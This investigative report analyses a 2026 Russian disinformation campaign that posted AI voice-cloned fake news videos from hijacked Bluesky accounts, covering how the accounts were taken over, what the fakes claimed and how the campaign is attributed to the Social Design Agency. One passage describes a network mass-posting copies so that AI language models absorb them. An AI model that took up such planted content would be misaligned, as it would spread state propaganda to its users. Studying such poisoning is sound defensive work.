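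Old, neglected accounts are especially exposed. Their owners have had no occasion to change the password and are less likely to have turned on newer protections such as two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, so that a leaked password is not enough to log in. Bluesky introduced it in April 2024, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Lock down your Bluesky account*, written that November for journalists moving to the network. Bluesky already had about three million users when it stopped requiring invitations in February 2024. Early users who lost interest would have had to come back to turn the protection on.

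The company's explanation fits its description of the hijacked accounts as mostly dormant, but it is an inference, and Bluesky called it only "likely". The company did not say how many of the affected owners had passwords in known leaks. Neither the Times nor AFP quotes an owner on whether the password was an old one used elsewhere.

Phishing could also explain some of the takeovers. The attacker tricks the owner into giving away the password, usually with a message that seems to come from the service. In March 2025, Bluesky described scammers who posed as the company in direct messages to artists, and in November it warned that it was seeing more phishing attempts against its users. Messages inside the app would be more likely to reach an active user like Wood than the dormant majority, but phishing emails could have reached dormant users too.

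The people who posted the videos may not have hacked the accounts themselves. VIGINUM's *Matriochka* (2024) found that most of the X accounts the operation used between September 2023 and February 2024 seemed to come from a commercial seller. Some still had the seller's name in their account names a few weeks before they joined the campaign. If the operators got their Bluesky accounts in a similar way, a criminal with no interest in Ukraine could have done the hacking. Traces of the break-in would then lead to the supplier, and investigators would need separate evidence to identify the buyer.

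Only Bluesky has reported that most of the hijacked accounts were dormant. If true, this is weak evidence against a breach of Bluesky's own login data, because thieves with that data could have entered active accounts too. They might still have preferred dormant accounts because the owners wouldn't notice.

With the account owners' consent, researchers could check whether the owners' email addresses appear in known leaks. They would need to compare the results with those of similar users whose accounts were not hijacked, since many ordinary addresses have leaked. If the victims' addresses appeared no more often than the comparison group's, leaked passwords would be a poor explanation.

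### Did the operators choose these people?

Linvill told AFP that the campaign "seems more targeted" than earlier uses of stolen accounts, and Joseph Bodnar of ISD took a similar view. But Bluesky described the accounts as mostly dormant, which suggests that the intruders took whatever accounts they could.

Both descriptions can be largely true, because the researchers were describing the owners and Bluesky was describing the accounts. A respected professor can have a neglected account, and this is probably quite common on Bluesky. The platform gained over 12 million users in roughly a month at the end of 2024, when many academics and journalists joined without leaving X. Someone who signed up that November, posted for a few weeks and then went back to X would have had an old, dormant account by April 2026. Gilbert, who posts rarely, comes close to this description, but Wood doesn't, because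 she used her account for work and had only been on holiday.

The operators could have produced the same result in several ways. They might have started with a list of journalists and academics and looked for their leaked passwords. They might have tried leaked passwords on a huge number of accounts and posted from every one that opened. Or they might have opened as many accounts as possible and then used the ones with a real name, a photo and some followers. With this last method, they would have had no particular victims in mind when they broke in, but would still have chosen whose names to use. That would fit both what the researchers saw and what Bluesky said.

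The operation's history makes it plausible that its operators chose the hijacked accounts at least partly on purpose. A year earlier, they had picked moderately known people to impersonate. VIGINUM also noticed that the operation's X accounts tagged journalists and organisations in each country in the same order every time, which suggests that someone was working from a prepared list.

But the known victims would make a strange list of targets. An operator who wanted credible witnesses on Ukraine or French politics would look for diplomats, defence analysts or correspondents in Paris, and would have little use for an anime artist or the editorial director of a video game show. Gilbert's expertise has nothing to do with French policing. If the operators chose these people, they seem to have wanted any respectable name, whether or not the person had a connection to the subject. Two of the victims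 are Wall Street Journal reporters, but this is weak evidence of an interest in that newspaper, since it has many staff on social media.

The known victims are also a misleading guide to the campaign, because hijackings of prominent people are much more likely to be reported. Ward's followers include other reporters, while a retired teacher who loses an account with 40 followers doesn't make the news. As an invented example, suppose that the operators hijacked 300 accounts, 30 of which belonged to people with some public profile, and that the press heard about one in five of the prominent cases and one in a hundred of the rest. It would then know of about six prominent victims and three others, so two-thirds of the reported victims would be prominent, compared with a tenth of all victims.

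Linvill's opinion deserves more weight than the newspapers' examples because it rests on a couple of hundred accounts. Researchers who search for the fake videos would find the retired teacher's account as well as the reporter's. Still, they can only find posts that stay online long enough for someone to see them, and posts from accounts with more followers are more likely to be seen. Clemson has not published its list of accounts or explained how the monitors compiled it.

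Such a list could help show whether the intruders picked accounts at random. Quelle and colleagues, in their study of the migration from Twitter, matched about 50,000 academics to accounts in a census of 16.7 million Bluesky users, or roughly 0.3% of the total. A random 200 of those accounts would include, on average, fewer than one of these academics. The study covered only some of the world's academics, but even if ten times as many were on Bluesky, the average would be only about six. A list with 40 professors on it would therefore almost certainly not be random.

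It could, however, be the result of a biased one. Leaked passwords only open the accounts of people who reused them, and those people may not be typical of Bluesky users. Academics and journalists have used professional email addresses for decades to register for journals, conferences and newsletters, so they may well be overrepresented in old leaks. The fair comparison is therefore with other accounts of the same age and activity, preferably ones whose owners also appear in leaks.

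Outsiders could do part of this work now, since posts and follower lists on Bluesky are public. Anyone with the monitors' database could look up when each owner had last posted before the hijacking, how many followers the account had, and what the owner does for a living. That would test both Bluesky's statement about dormant accounts and the researchers' impression of the owners. Only Bluesky has the login records needed for the rest. If the intruders tried the passwords of hundreds of thousands of people in all kinds of jobs, they were not targeting particular people. If they got into many accounts but posted only from those with a recognisable owner, they chose which accounts to use after breaking in. A short series of login attempts, nearly all on the accounts of journalists and academics, would prove Linvill right.

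Until someone publishes such data, I think it's more likely that the hijackers broke into accounts first and then chose which to use than that they started with a hand-picked list of victims. Choosing afterward takes little effort, and it explains why the owners are respectable but otherwise have so little in common.

### How new was the tactic?

Bluesky's safety team was right that the tactic was old, since Matryoshka had used other people's accounts on X from at least November 2023. VIGINUM wrote in June 2024 that some of the operation's accounts might have been bought or compromised. Many of them were old accounts that had recently promoted cryptocurrencies. Recorded Future's *Operation Overload Impersonates Media to Influence 2024 US Election* (2024) also describes "likely hijacked" accounts that spread Matryoshka's content alongside posts about cryptocurrency, and says Doppelgänger had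 used the same tactic.

Hijacking prominent people's accounts is not new either, but it has mostly been done by criminals. The Record's *‘Yes, this is real’* lists government agencies, actors, politicians and news outlets among the victims on X. The intruders choose these accounts for their large audiences and often use them to sell fraudulent products. Matryoshka, by contrast, used its hijacked X accounts to post a fake or tag journalists under it, and it hardly mattered whose accounts they were.

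Bodnar told the Times that the Bluesky hijackings showed "a level of sophistication beyond what we usually see". Trying leaked passwords takes very little sophistication, so his judgement holds only if the operators chose whose accounts to hijack. If they posted from whatever accounts they could open, they were doing what they had long done on X, and the victims were more respectable only because of who uses Bluesky. Bodnar sounded less surprised in a later comment to AFP, which ISD's *Russian influence operation hijacks Bluesky accounts to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda* (2026) repeats. He called hacking "a logical next step" for an operation that already stole logos and cloned voices.

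Linvill's claim was narrower and concerned only scale. A couple of hundred hijacked accounts is more than the 20 or so that CheckFirst identified among 100 accounts on X in 2024. But those 100 were only a sample, and Recorded Future gives no total for the hijacked accounts it observed. Probably nobody has counted them all, because the owners of obscure, abandoned accounts rarely report a theft. The Bluesky campaign may be the largest of its kind, or just the first in which enough of the victims were journalists for people to notice.

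Russian networks still create new accounts as well as hijacking existing ones. In November 2026, Portal Kombat, a Russian network that mass-produces pro-Kremlin news sites, began registering accounts on independent servers that use Bluesky's AT Protocol, according to IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026). It looks for servers that let anyone sign up and may be unmonitored. IFTAS believes the aim is to publish thousands of copies of the same posts so that AI language models absorb them. The accounts don't need a reputation or followers for that purpose.

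## What did the posts claim, and what did AI contribute?

Nobody has published a collection of the posts from the hijacked accounts, and Bluesky and the accounts' owners have deleted many of them. Press reports describe only four, one in a single vague phrase. But researchers and fact-checkers catalogued hundreds of other Matryoshka fakes from the same months, and these give a fair idea of what the other posts from the hijacked accounts probably looked like.

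### The posts from the hijacked accounts

The video on Ben Gilbert's account looked like a news report and blamed a shortage of police officers in France on the country's support for Ukraine. France does support Ukraine, and a police shortage is easy to believe, so the false part is the connection between the two. The operators made the same argument about housing in Spain that November. Alex Ward's account posted "some story about France and Ukraine", which could have been this video or a similar one.

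A video posted from a Hollywood filmmaker's account seemed to show a Canadian police official criticising Emmanuel Macron. The Star reported that someone had doctored it with AI. The article doesn't name the official or quote the invented criticism.

The short video on Pamela Wood's account had a caption crediting the New York Post with a story that linked Ukraine to the man accused of trying to kill Donald Trump. The shooting at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner was on 25 April 2026, and Bluesky suspended Wood's account on 28 April, so the operators made and posted the fake within three days.

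The video was probably part of a larger set. The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Matryoshka bots spread disinfo about “Ukrainian trail” in Trump assassination attempt* (2026) lists nine false stories about the shooting that the collective Antibot4Navalny found. One cites the New York Post for a note supposedly left in the suspect's car. The note accused Trump of abandoning Ukraine and explained the attack as an attempt to "save an entire nation". This may well be the story that Wood's account posted, though no source confirms it.

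Several of the nine stories support each other. In a fake CNN report, the FBI was looking for a Ukrainian father and son who had worked as housekeepers at the hotel and might have given the gunman a floor plan. A fake Washington Post report added a third Ukrainian, who had supposedly entered the US from Mexico with the other two and exchanged messages with the gunman. Someone who saw both videos might take the second as confirmation of the first.

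Other stories attributed invented statements to real people. A fake BBC video made it seem that Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, had warned that European intelligence services would use an American supporter of Ukraine to kill Trump. Another video claimed that the actor Pedro Pascal had expressed support for the gunman.

The theme was still circulating six weeks later, on 8 June, when an account on X posted a video claiming that the suspect had repeatedly visited the Ukrainian embassy. The video carried the logo of the Associated Press (AP). The AP said it had nothing to do with the video, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE AP Report Said Cole Allen Visited Ukrainian Embassy* (2026). The video resembles Matryoshka's work, but anyone can copy a logo, so the resemblance is weak evidence of who made it.

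### The fakes about Armenia

The Times reported that most of the posts were about France and Armenia, but it did not describe any of the ones about Armenia. The best guide to their content is Matryoshka's posts about Armenia on other platforms, mainly X.

In autumn 2025, The Insider's *Pro-Kremlin Matryoshka bot network publishes AI-generated images mocking Armenia’s PM Nikol Pashinyan* reported that the operation had begun targeting Armenia's June 2026 election eight months ahead, its longest lead time so far. It had started three and a half months before the 2024 US election and five and a half months before Moldova's 2025 election. The early videos about Armenia appeared on X and Bluesky, disguised as Western news reports.

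In the Euronews article *Pro-Kremlin actors launch large scale disinformation campaign targeting Armenia's elections*, Schumann and Paternoster (2026) count 343 fake videos by early May. They say the campaign began in early March, but that can only be when a more intense phase began. By the end of May, Antibot4Navalny had counted nearly 400 over the previous eight months.

Lee (2026), in *Russia Takes Aim at Armenia*, examined a single week in May for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. Matryoshka published 31 fake reports about Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan that week, imitating 17 outlets. The most common theme (38%) was that Pashinyan was losing support at home and abroad. A quarter of the reports accused him of election fraud or of running influence campaigns in his own favour, and 12% accused him of leading Armenia into a war with Russia. The rest included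 stories about cancer, sexual misconduct and pressure on the press.

The war theme often involved France. Antibot4Navalny found more than a dozen videos about a supposed secret deal in which Macron would help Pashinyan win the election and Armenia would then attack Russia. The plot is absurd, since Armenia has about three million people, but it gave voters a reason to fear a Pashinyan victory and let the operators attack both leaders in one video.

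France had appeared in fakes about Armenian politics before. In February 2026, a video on X with the logo of the French magazine Le Point claimed that 70% of members of Pashinyan's party had applied for French citizenship. Its subtitles called this "France's direct interference in Armenia's political life", according to *FIP: Le Point logo used in false Armenia report* (2026), which summarises work by the Armenian fact-checking site FIP.

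The operators also used the same people in more than one fake. Pashinyan's press secretary, Nazeli Baghdasaryan, supposedly mocked Trump after the shooting in Washington, and on 11 May supposedly confirmed that NATO instructors were in Armenia. Later that month, a fake Euronews report claimed that Pashinyan had assaulted her assistant. None of this happened. A press secretary is a convenient choice for a forger because the job is to speak for the prime minister.

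The campaign continued after Pashinyan's party won on 7 June. *Bot network spreads election disinformation*, an article on the Armenian news site PanARMENIAN, describes a new set of fakes about France, Armenia and invented leaked documents. According to The Insider, one fake video with the logo of the German site T-Online claimed that the French politician Catherine Vautrin had called Armenians "savages" in leaked correspondence. It also used the name of Lars Wienand, a T-Online journalist whose identity the operators misused again in the German campaign.

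Manasyan (2026) reported for FIP that bots also commented in Armenian under the operation's posts on X for the first time in June, and that many of the comments were nearly identical. It is odd that a campaign about an Armenian election took so long to add comments in Armenian. Perhaps the operators cared more about how the outside world saw Pashinyan, or perhaps they were targeting Armenian voters by other means.

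### Why France and Armenia?

France leads the European effort to support Ukraine, and Matryoshka had been attacking France for years. In early 2025, France was the operation's second most frequent target after Germany, which was holding an election, and Macron was the politician it mentioned most. The April 2027 presidential election gives the operators another reason to target France, because a French voter who thinks that aid to Ukraine causes police shortages may prefer a candidate who promises to end that aid.

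Armenia was a more recent priority. In March 2025, its parliament voted to begin the process of joining the EU. In early May 2026, a month before the election, the country hosted its first summit with the EU, which Macron attended. Days later, Vladimir Putin compared Armenia with Ukraine and said the war there had begun with Ukraine's attempt to join the EU. The fake videos about a coming war with Russia were a cruder version of a warning Putin was giving in public.

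The accusations of election fraud also resembled an official Russian claim. Schumann and Paternoster report that as early as January, Russia had claimed that the EU was encouraging the Armenian government to rig the vote. The resemblance doesn't prove coordination, because a contractor who wants to please the Kremlin can simply follow the news.

Ella Murray, an analyst at Clemson, told Euronews that Russian campaigns were targeting Armenia, like Moldova and Hungary, to "discredit pro-Western candidates and reassert regional influence". Storm-1516, another Russian operation, targeted Armenia more often than any other country between April 2025 and April 2026, according to ISD figures in *Armenian election campaign features rampant Russian disinformation* (2026). Armenia ranked third among Matryoshka's targets, behind Ukraine and France.

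These reasons explain the choice of subjects better than the choice of Bluesky. Few Armenian voters were likely to see a video on an American journalist's account, but English-speaking journalists and academics were much more likely to, which fits an operation that wants Western newsrooms to notice its fakes. According to The Star's article, Russian outlets also cite such posts as evidence of what the West thinks. A post from a real American's account would suit that purpose well.

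Matryoshka also kept posting on Bluesky about other subjects. In mid-2026, The Insider's *Pro-Kremlin Matryoshka bot network spreads fakes about purported European conflict* described videos on X and Bluesky about a supposed split between the EU and the Baltic states, including one with Le Figaro's branding.

### How a typical clip is made

Matryoshka's best-known type of AI video starts with a real recording. The operators look for a short clip of someone introducing themselves, and universities publish many of these to advertise their courses and research. King's College London, for example, had posted a reel that began with the theatre professor Alan Read saying hello and giving his name.

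The operators keep the first few seconds of the original video, so the viewer sees and hears the real person. Then the picture changes to stock footage or photographs, and the voice seems to continue, but the speech is now synthetic. Voice-cloning software needs only a recording of someone speaking to produce new sentences in a similar voice, and the original video can supply that recording.

Cutting away from the speaker makes the forgery much easier because only the sound has to be convincing. If the face stayed on screen, the operators would have to alter the lips to match the new words, and viewers are good at noticing a mismatch. Viewers are also used to such cuts, because real news reports show other pictures while someone talks.

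The Insider's *Fake AI versions of world-renowned academics are spreading claims* describes one example, a fake based on a video about folklore, including vampires, by the University of Bristol historian Ronald Hutton. In the fake, Hutton begins by discussing the study of folklore, then a portrait of Volodymyr Zelensky appears and the cloned voice calls the Ukrainian president a vampire who feeds on the lives of his soldiers. Keeping the original subject makes the transition less abrupt. The university analysed the video at The Insider's request and confirmed the use of AI, and Hutton said that the political statements were not his.

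The next step is to add subtitles and, in many videos, the logo of a news outlet. If the original is already a news report, the operators don't have to forge the logo. The fake Euronews video about Pashinyan from 22 May 2026 opened with a clip from a real programme presented by the correspondent Méabh Mc Mahon. According to Lee, it then cut to stock footage of Pashinyan, and a clone of Mc Mahon's voice read out the claims about cancer and assault.

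Finally, the operators write a caption and post the video. When Matryoshka first came to Bluesky, they used captions such as "Do you think that's true?" and tagged news outlets and fact-checkers, according to The Insider's *Russian disinfo network “Matryoshka” is migrating to Bluesky*. All four videos that researchers had found there by then combined a real introduction with a cloned voice, and all had already appeared on X.

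The real opening is a disadvantage for the operators because it leads fact-checkers to the original. Anyone who recognises the university or searches for a frame from the video can find the full recording and hear what the person actually said. AFP exposed the fake law professor from Aix-Marseille this way. The original recording is much better proof than a program's estimate that a voice sounds synthetic.

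### Why use little-known experts?

ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025) found that in early 2025 the operation cloned the voices of academics about four times as often as those of people from other sectors. According to ISD, this is because viewers respect academics as experts but usually don't know what they look or sound like.

A mediocre voice clone of a lecturer in Montpellier is good enough, because hardly anyone outside the lecturer's field knows their voice or politics. The genuine introduction has also just told viewers the lecturer's job and university. By contrast, most people have heard Macron speak hundreds of times and might notice if a clone of him had the wrong rhythm or expressed an unlikely opinion.

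A denial also tends to come later from a professor than from a president. Journalists can check a president's supposed remarks by calling the press office and comparing dozens of recordings, while a professor may not even know that the video exists. Mosolova reported for the BBC in February 2026, in *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns*, that Read found out when an obscure account tagged him in the video. In it, his cloned voice attacked Macron and described Western leaders as passengers on a Titanic named "European Union". Read, who has no connection to politics, called the words "utterly alien to me". NewsGuard thought that Matryoshka was likely responsible, because the video resembled its other work.

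The method is weak because the expertise is often irrelevant. A theatre professor has no special knowledge of the EU, and a viewer who notices the introduction might wonder why a folklorist is discussing the war. The operators apparently expect a speaker's title to impress people more than the speaker's field.

Matryoshka soon stopped relying on academics. According to ISD, the share of its X posts that impersonated media organisations rose from 50% to 70% in the second quarter of 2025, while posts that impersonated individuals became rare. The campaign still sometimes impersonated individuals in 2026, as in the cases of Read and the Canadian police official.

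### What researchers had found by 2025

Two studies from 2025 provide most of the figures on Matryoshka's use of AI. Both came out about a year before the Bluesky hijackings, so they describe the operation's usual methods, not the hijacked posts.

The ISD study covers January to March 2025. Its analysts reviewed 135 posts, videos and images from X. Together, these targeted ten countries in ten languages and used the logos of 81 organisations or the voices of their staff. More than three-quarters of the organisations were media outlets, universities or law enforcement agencies. DW's branding appeared most often, in 15 videos.

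Roughly 40% of the videos combined what appeared to be real footage with AI-generated speech. The share of all 135 items was lower, because they also included doctored headlines and pictures of graffiti. ISD found the material by searching for subjects and countries that Russian operations often target, and X had removed some posts before the analysts could record them. The 40% figure is therefore a good estimate for the sample but a rougher one for the whole operation.

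Most of the other videos were simpler clips with a news outlet's logo and a false claim. Nearly a third of all content attacked NATO countries' support for Ukraine, for example with fake quotes from respectable sources or stories about Ukrainian officials buying mansions with foreign aid. Before the German election, the operation used the names of intelligence agencies to warn of terrorist attacks at polling stations. ISD thought many of these claims were too extreme to convince anyone and considered the subtler ones, such as invented criticism of Trump by European politicians, potentially more harmful. By that standard, the video about French police was one of the potentially more harmful fakes.

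The other study is the third report by CheckFirst and Reset Tech, which covers September 2024 to May 2025. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a WIRED article by David Gilbert (2025), reports that the researchers found 587 separate fakes from those eight months, compared with 230 from July 2023 to June 2024. The monthly average rose from about 19 fakes to about 73. The total number of videos rose from 150 in the earlier period to 367 in the later one. CheckFirst counted over 180 people and institutions whose identities the operation had used.

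CheckFirst and Reset Tech concluded that most of the 587 items, and most of the videos, involved AI. Their finding is not directly comparable with ISD's 40%, which covers only synthetic speech over real footage, because they also counted other uses of AI, collected material from more platforms and looked at a longer period.

The researchers found no sign of custom software. The operators seem to have used voice and image generators that anyone can get online. The researchers could identify only one with any confidence, Flux AI, a text-to-image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. The detection service SightEngine gave a 99% likelihood that Flux had made several of the fake pictures, some of them presented as scenes of Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris. The researchers also got very similar pictures from Flux with prompts such as "angry Muslim men".

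Other image generators might produce similar pictures from the same words, which weakens the second test as evidence. The files contained no metadata that could have settled the matter. Nobody has publicly identified the program that cloned the voices.

One fake video in the report, which appeared on X in February 2025, seems to show Isabelle Bourdon, a senior lecturer at the University of Montpellier, calling on Germans to riot and vote for the far-right AfD. In the original, from the university's YouTube channel, she talks about winning a social science prize.

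### What did AI change?

AI let the operators imitate experts' voices. In the first year, their videos relied mostly on subtitles, music and old footage, and quotes from experts appeared only as text on the screen. With voice cloning, viewers could hear the quote in what sounded like the expert's voice. This is the only part of the operation that would have been very difficult without AI, because the operators would have needed someone who could convincingly imitate each professor.

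AI probably also increased the number of posts. CheckFirst and Reset Tech say that free AI tools drove the rise in output, and that the operators used them to tell the same story in several formats, which the researchers call "content amalgamation". This is plausible, since a picture that used to take an hour in an editing program now takes seconds. But other factors may explain part of the increase. The second period included elections in the US and Germany, and by then the researchers knew where to look and more newsrooms knew whom to send the emails to. More money or staff could also have raised output.

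AI changed the languages the operation used less than one might expect. When the fake professors appeared on X, Antibot4Navalny saw the operation post in Dutch, Spanish, Indonesian, Thai and Portuguese for the first time. Yet English rose from 69% of the posts in the first quarter of 2025 to 96% in the second, and nearly all the posts about Germany's 2026 state elections were also in English. Translation had become almost free, so cost can't have been the main reason for posting mostly in English.

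AI has not made the fakes much better either. *Cheap Tricks*, a study by the social network analysis company Graphika of nine influence operations of this kind, found that AI had increased their speed and scale while the quality remained low. In its German campaign of 2026, for example, Matryoshka misspelled names and mixed up politicians.

Newer tools can generate a whole person, not just a voice. In late December 2025, TikTok videos of AI-generated young Polish women calling for Poland to leave the EU went viral. The Polish government blamed Russia, though Mosolova's article doesn't connect the videos with Matryoshka. Fact-checkers can't look for an original recording when the speaker is invented, but an invented speaker also lacks the credibility that comes from a real person's university or employer.

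### What needed no AI?

Many of the techniques that make Matryoshka's fakes deceptive predate generative AI. Anyone can copy a logo from a broadcaster's website onto a video. The Le Point video about French citizenship needed only a copied logo and subtitles. A false quote from Pedro Pascal, or a caption that changes the meaning of a real picture, needs even less.

Debunk.org, which received 339 of the operation's emails, measured how much of the material was AI-generated. *AI-powered Propaganda Operation “Overload”* describes how its analysts ran 106 images from the emails through detection software. They judged about 83% of the images manipulated or misleading, but only 34% fully or partly AI-generated. The 34% figure is uncertain because such software gives probabilities. For example, it rated one fake graffiti picture at 64%, and the analysts classified the picture as "likely AI-generated".

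The rest of the images required little technology. In one, somebody had used ordinary editing software to add graffiti with the word "UKROTTEN" to a photo of a real building. Detection software found the edit but no sign of AI. Another claimed that a Ukrainian man in Poland had lived with his mother's corpse for more than a year to collect state benefits. The real case involved an Austrian man in Austria and happened before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

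The emails weren't AI-generated either, according to CheckFirst and Reset Tech. This is a little surprising, since a chatbot could easily have varied the repetitive text that helped fact-checkers in the Balkans recognise the emails.

As far as anyone knows, AI played no part in the campaign's most unusual feature, the large-scale use of real people's accounts. If Bluesky is right that the intruders used leaked passwords, they relied on a technique that criminals had used for many years before anyone could clone a voice. A program can try leaked passwords without AI.

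### How many of the Bluesky clips used AI?

The video with the Canadian police official is the only one from a hijacked account that public reports identify as AI-made. The Times doesn't say how anyone established this, or whether AI changed the voice, the face or both. Its descriptions of the videos on Gilbert's and Wood's accounts don't mention AI, and Ward's description of his post is too short to tell whether AI was used. AFP's report mentions AI only when Joseph Bodnar of ISD describes what the operation had done before.

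The true number is surely higher. About 40% of the videos in Matryoshka's German campaign a few months later seem to have had AI voiceovers. If the hijacked accounts posted a similar mix, hundreds of the posts Bluesky removed would have contained synthetic speech, though this estimate extrapolates from a different campaign. The number of different AI videos could be much smaller than the number of posts, because the operators may have posted the same video from many accounts.

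Clemson and the dTeam could probably answer the question from the posts they collected. For each video that shows a real person, they could look for the original recording and check where the speech differs. A video with an anonymous narrator would be harder to judge, because there is no original to compare it with and a Russian contractor can hire a person to read a script instead of using AI.

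## Who ran the campaign, and how strong is the evidence?

Clemson attributes the campaign to the Social Design Agency (SDA), which works for the Kremlin. This attribution depends on three claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The posts on the hijacked accounts very likely came from the Matryoshka operation. The SDA probably runs Matryoshka, but little of the evidence for this is public, and several organisations that have studied the operation closely do not say that the SDA runs it. Leaked documents and government statements very strongly support the third claim, that the SDA takes its orders from the Russian government.

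### The Social Design Agency

Much of what outsiders know about the SDA comes from its own files, which hackers have obtained at least twice. After a hack in 2024, journalists and academics went through thousands of internal documents. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), which Lund University published with the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, uses more than 3,000 of them to assess the firm's capabilities, methods and internal communication. It argues that the SDA is part of a long-term information war backed by the Russian state, and criticises some earlier research on Doppelgänger.

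A later leak points to Sofiya Zakharova as the firm's supervisor. She is an official in the Presidential Administration, the office that serves Vladimir Putin. The leak includes screenshots from a chat server used by Zakharova, SDA employees and people from other organisations that produce propaganda for the Kremlin. The group gnidaproject, which investigates Russian disinformation, writes in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination with the Presidential Administration* that the screenshots very likely came from Zakharova's account. The group believes that she coordinates the overall production of disinformation for foreign audiences, including the SDA's share.

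In one conversation, Zakharova sent a contact, probably an assistant, a list of questions about the 2024 hack for Ilya Gambashidze and Nikolay Tupikin, the two men behind the SDA's operations. (Tupikin formally heads another company, Struktura, which gnidaproject considers part of the same business.) She asked why Gambashidze had taken notes on closed meetings, how a foreign intelligence agency had so easily entered a network that Tupikin was supposed to protect, and whether either man was working for another country. An official would be unlikely to question the managers of an independent company this way.

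In October 2026, The Insider published an investigation based on hacked correspondence between the SDA and the Presidential Administration. *Putin's “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026) traces the team to 2022, when the Presidential Administration under Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior Putin aide, set it up with Gambashidze, a public relations specialist. Its task was "natively promoting Russian narratives in unfriendly countries", which in practice meant making propaganda look like local news. The team has hundreds of members. Foreign Ministry staff and graduates of MGIMO, the university that trains Russian diplomats, write fake Western news reports in several languages. Designers make deepfakes, and political strategists use AI to identify the most sensitive issues in each country.

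The correspondence also contains individual assignments. In early June 2024, one operative was told to find material to discredit the Paris Olympics. Suggestions included a guide to protecting oneself from terrorism and infections. Lyndell also describes a folder of press coverage that the SDA prepared for the Presidential Administration, so the firm both received tasks and reported back on them.

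Lyndell and gnidaproject may have used some of the same stolen files, so their reports don't necessarily confirm each other. Whoever steals documents can also leave some out or alter them. But governments and technology companies had linked the SDA to influence operations before anyone published its files, and the leaks are consistent with their findings.

On 11 May 2026, Britain sanctioned 49 people who work for the SDA, including junior staff. The first ten in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Sanctions Notice* (2026) are a social media analyst, a writer and editor, and eight "social media commenters". The UK government also mentions translators and video makers. If the "hundreds" in Lyndell's description of the team means at least 200 people, Britain has sanctioned at most a quarter of them.

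The sanctions freeze the employees' assets in Britain and ban them from travelling there. They also require social networks to take reasonable steps to keep people in the UK from seeing content these employees provide. A network can only do this if it knows which posts are theirs, so identifying who ran the Bluesky campaign has legal consequences.

The SDA did not respond when The New York Times asked for comment, according to The Star. Neither the Times nor AFP quotes a denial from the firm or from the Russian government.

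### Doppelgänger

The SDA is best known for the Doppelgänger operation, which EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, exposed in September 2022. Its *Doppelganger Hub* (2022, since updated) describes how the operators register web addresses that resemble those of Le Monde, The Guardian, Der Spiegel or Fox News but have cheap endings such as ".ltd" or ".online", then fill the sites with articles that look like the outlets' own. They have also copied the websites of NATO and the French foreign ministry to announce invented measures, such as a tax to support Ukraine.

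To attract readers, the operators bought Facebook advertisements through thousands of pages, using each page for a single advertisement before abandoning it. They also posted links in comments from fake profiles. In one network, every profile had the first name Odette and supposedly worked for Netflix. The operators routed the links through several other addresses to get past Facebook's blocks. The fake sites showed their content only to visitors from the target country, so a visitor from France, for example, could not see an article meant for Germans.

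Registering addresses, renting servers and paying for advertisements leaves records that investigators can follow. In December 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook, attributed Doppelgänger to Struktura and the SDA, and VIGINUM confirmed this in June 2023. The EU sanctioned both companies that July, and the US did so in March 2024. In September 2024, the US Department of Justice published an affidavit detailing the operation's goals and internal organisation.

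Matryoshka leaves far fewer traces of this kind because it mostly posts videos and pictures on other companies' platforms. It can put Le Monde's logo on a video without running its own copy of Le Monde's website. This is probably one reason researchers have had more trouble identifying the people behind it.

### What kinds of evidence are there?

Attribution is strongest when several kinds of evidence point to the same culprit. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a report by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and a Ukrainian government centre, distinguishes technical, behavioural and contextual evidence. (Pamment also co-wrote the Swedish study of the SDA.) Technical evidence includes IP addresses, website registrations and payments. Behavioural evidence covers how the operators work, such as how their accounts support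 each other. Contextual evidence covers what they say, when they say it and who benefits.

Any of these can come from open sources, a company's private data or secret intelligence. The table applies the three categories to the Bluesky hijackings.

| Kind of evidence | What is public | Who could have more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | Only Bluesky's statement that the intruders probably used leaked passwords | Bluesky, which can see logins; intelligence agencies; whoever sold or supplied the accounts |
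| Behavioural | The posts came in waves, from real accounts that were mostly dormant | Clemson and the dTeam, from their list of accounts and the times of the posts |
| Contextual | Descriptions of a few fake reports, and the main subjects of the rest | Clemson, the dTeam and Bluesky, if they kept copies of the posts |

Smith and colleagues consider technical evidence relatively objective, and they count payments among the clearest evidence of who controls an operation. But payment records are the hardest evidence to get, because banks and payment companies rarely share them except with the police. Behaviour and content are easier to observe but easier to copy, and many operations post at similar times about similar subjects, so behaviour alone rarely settles an attribution. Almost everything the public knows about the hijackings is behavioural or contextual.

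An earlier ISD investigation, which Smith and colleagues use as an example, shows what good technical evidence looks like. After the EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in 2022, ISD searched for websites carrying their material under other names. It counted a site as part of the network only if at least two technical details matched, such as an IP address and the code a site uses to measure its traffic. Nobody has published a comparable match for the Bluesky campaign.

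Attributions also range from identifying only a country to naming an organisation, showing that it acted for a government, or even identifying the staff involved. Bluesky named only the country for some 2025 operations. Clemson attributes the hijackings to a specific company working for a specific government, which requires more evidence than naming a country. No one has publicly named an individual who took over an account or posted from one.

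Smith and colleagues recommend that analysts state their confidence, define the words they use for it and explain where evidence is missing. They also warn about inherited attributions. Organisations often rely on each other's conclusions because few can investigate a whole campaign. This is reasonable when the original work is good, but five organisations repeating one finding still provide only one piece of evidence. In the published comments, Clemson gives no confidence level and doesn't say which parts of the attribution it established itself.

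### Did the posts come from Matryoshka?

Clemson and the dTeam know Matryoshka well because they had investigated its impersonation accounts on Bluesky a year earlier. A researcher who has watched hundreds of the operation's videos can probably recognise another one quite reliably. The evidence that outsiders can check supports their conclusion, but it consists of resemblances.

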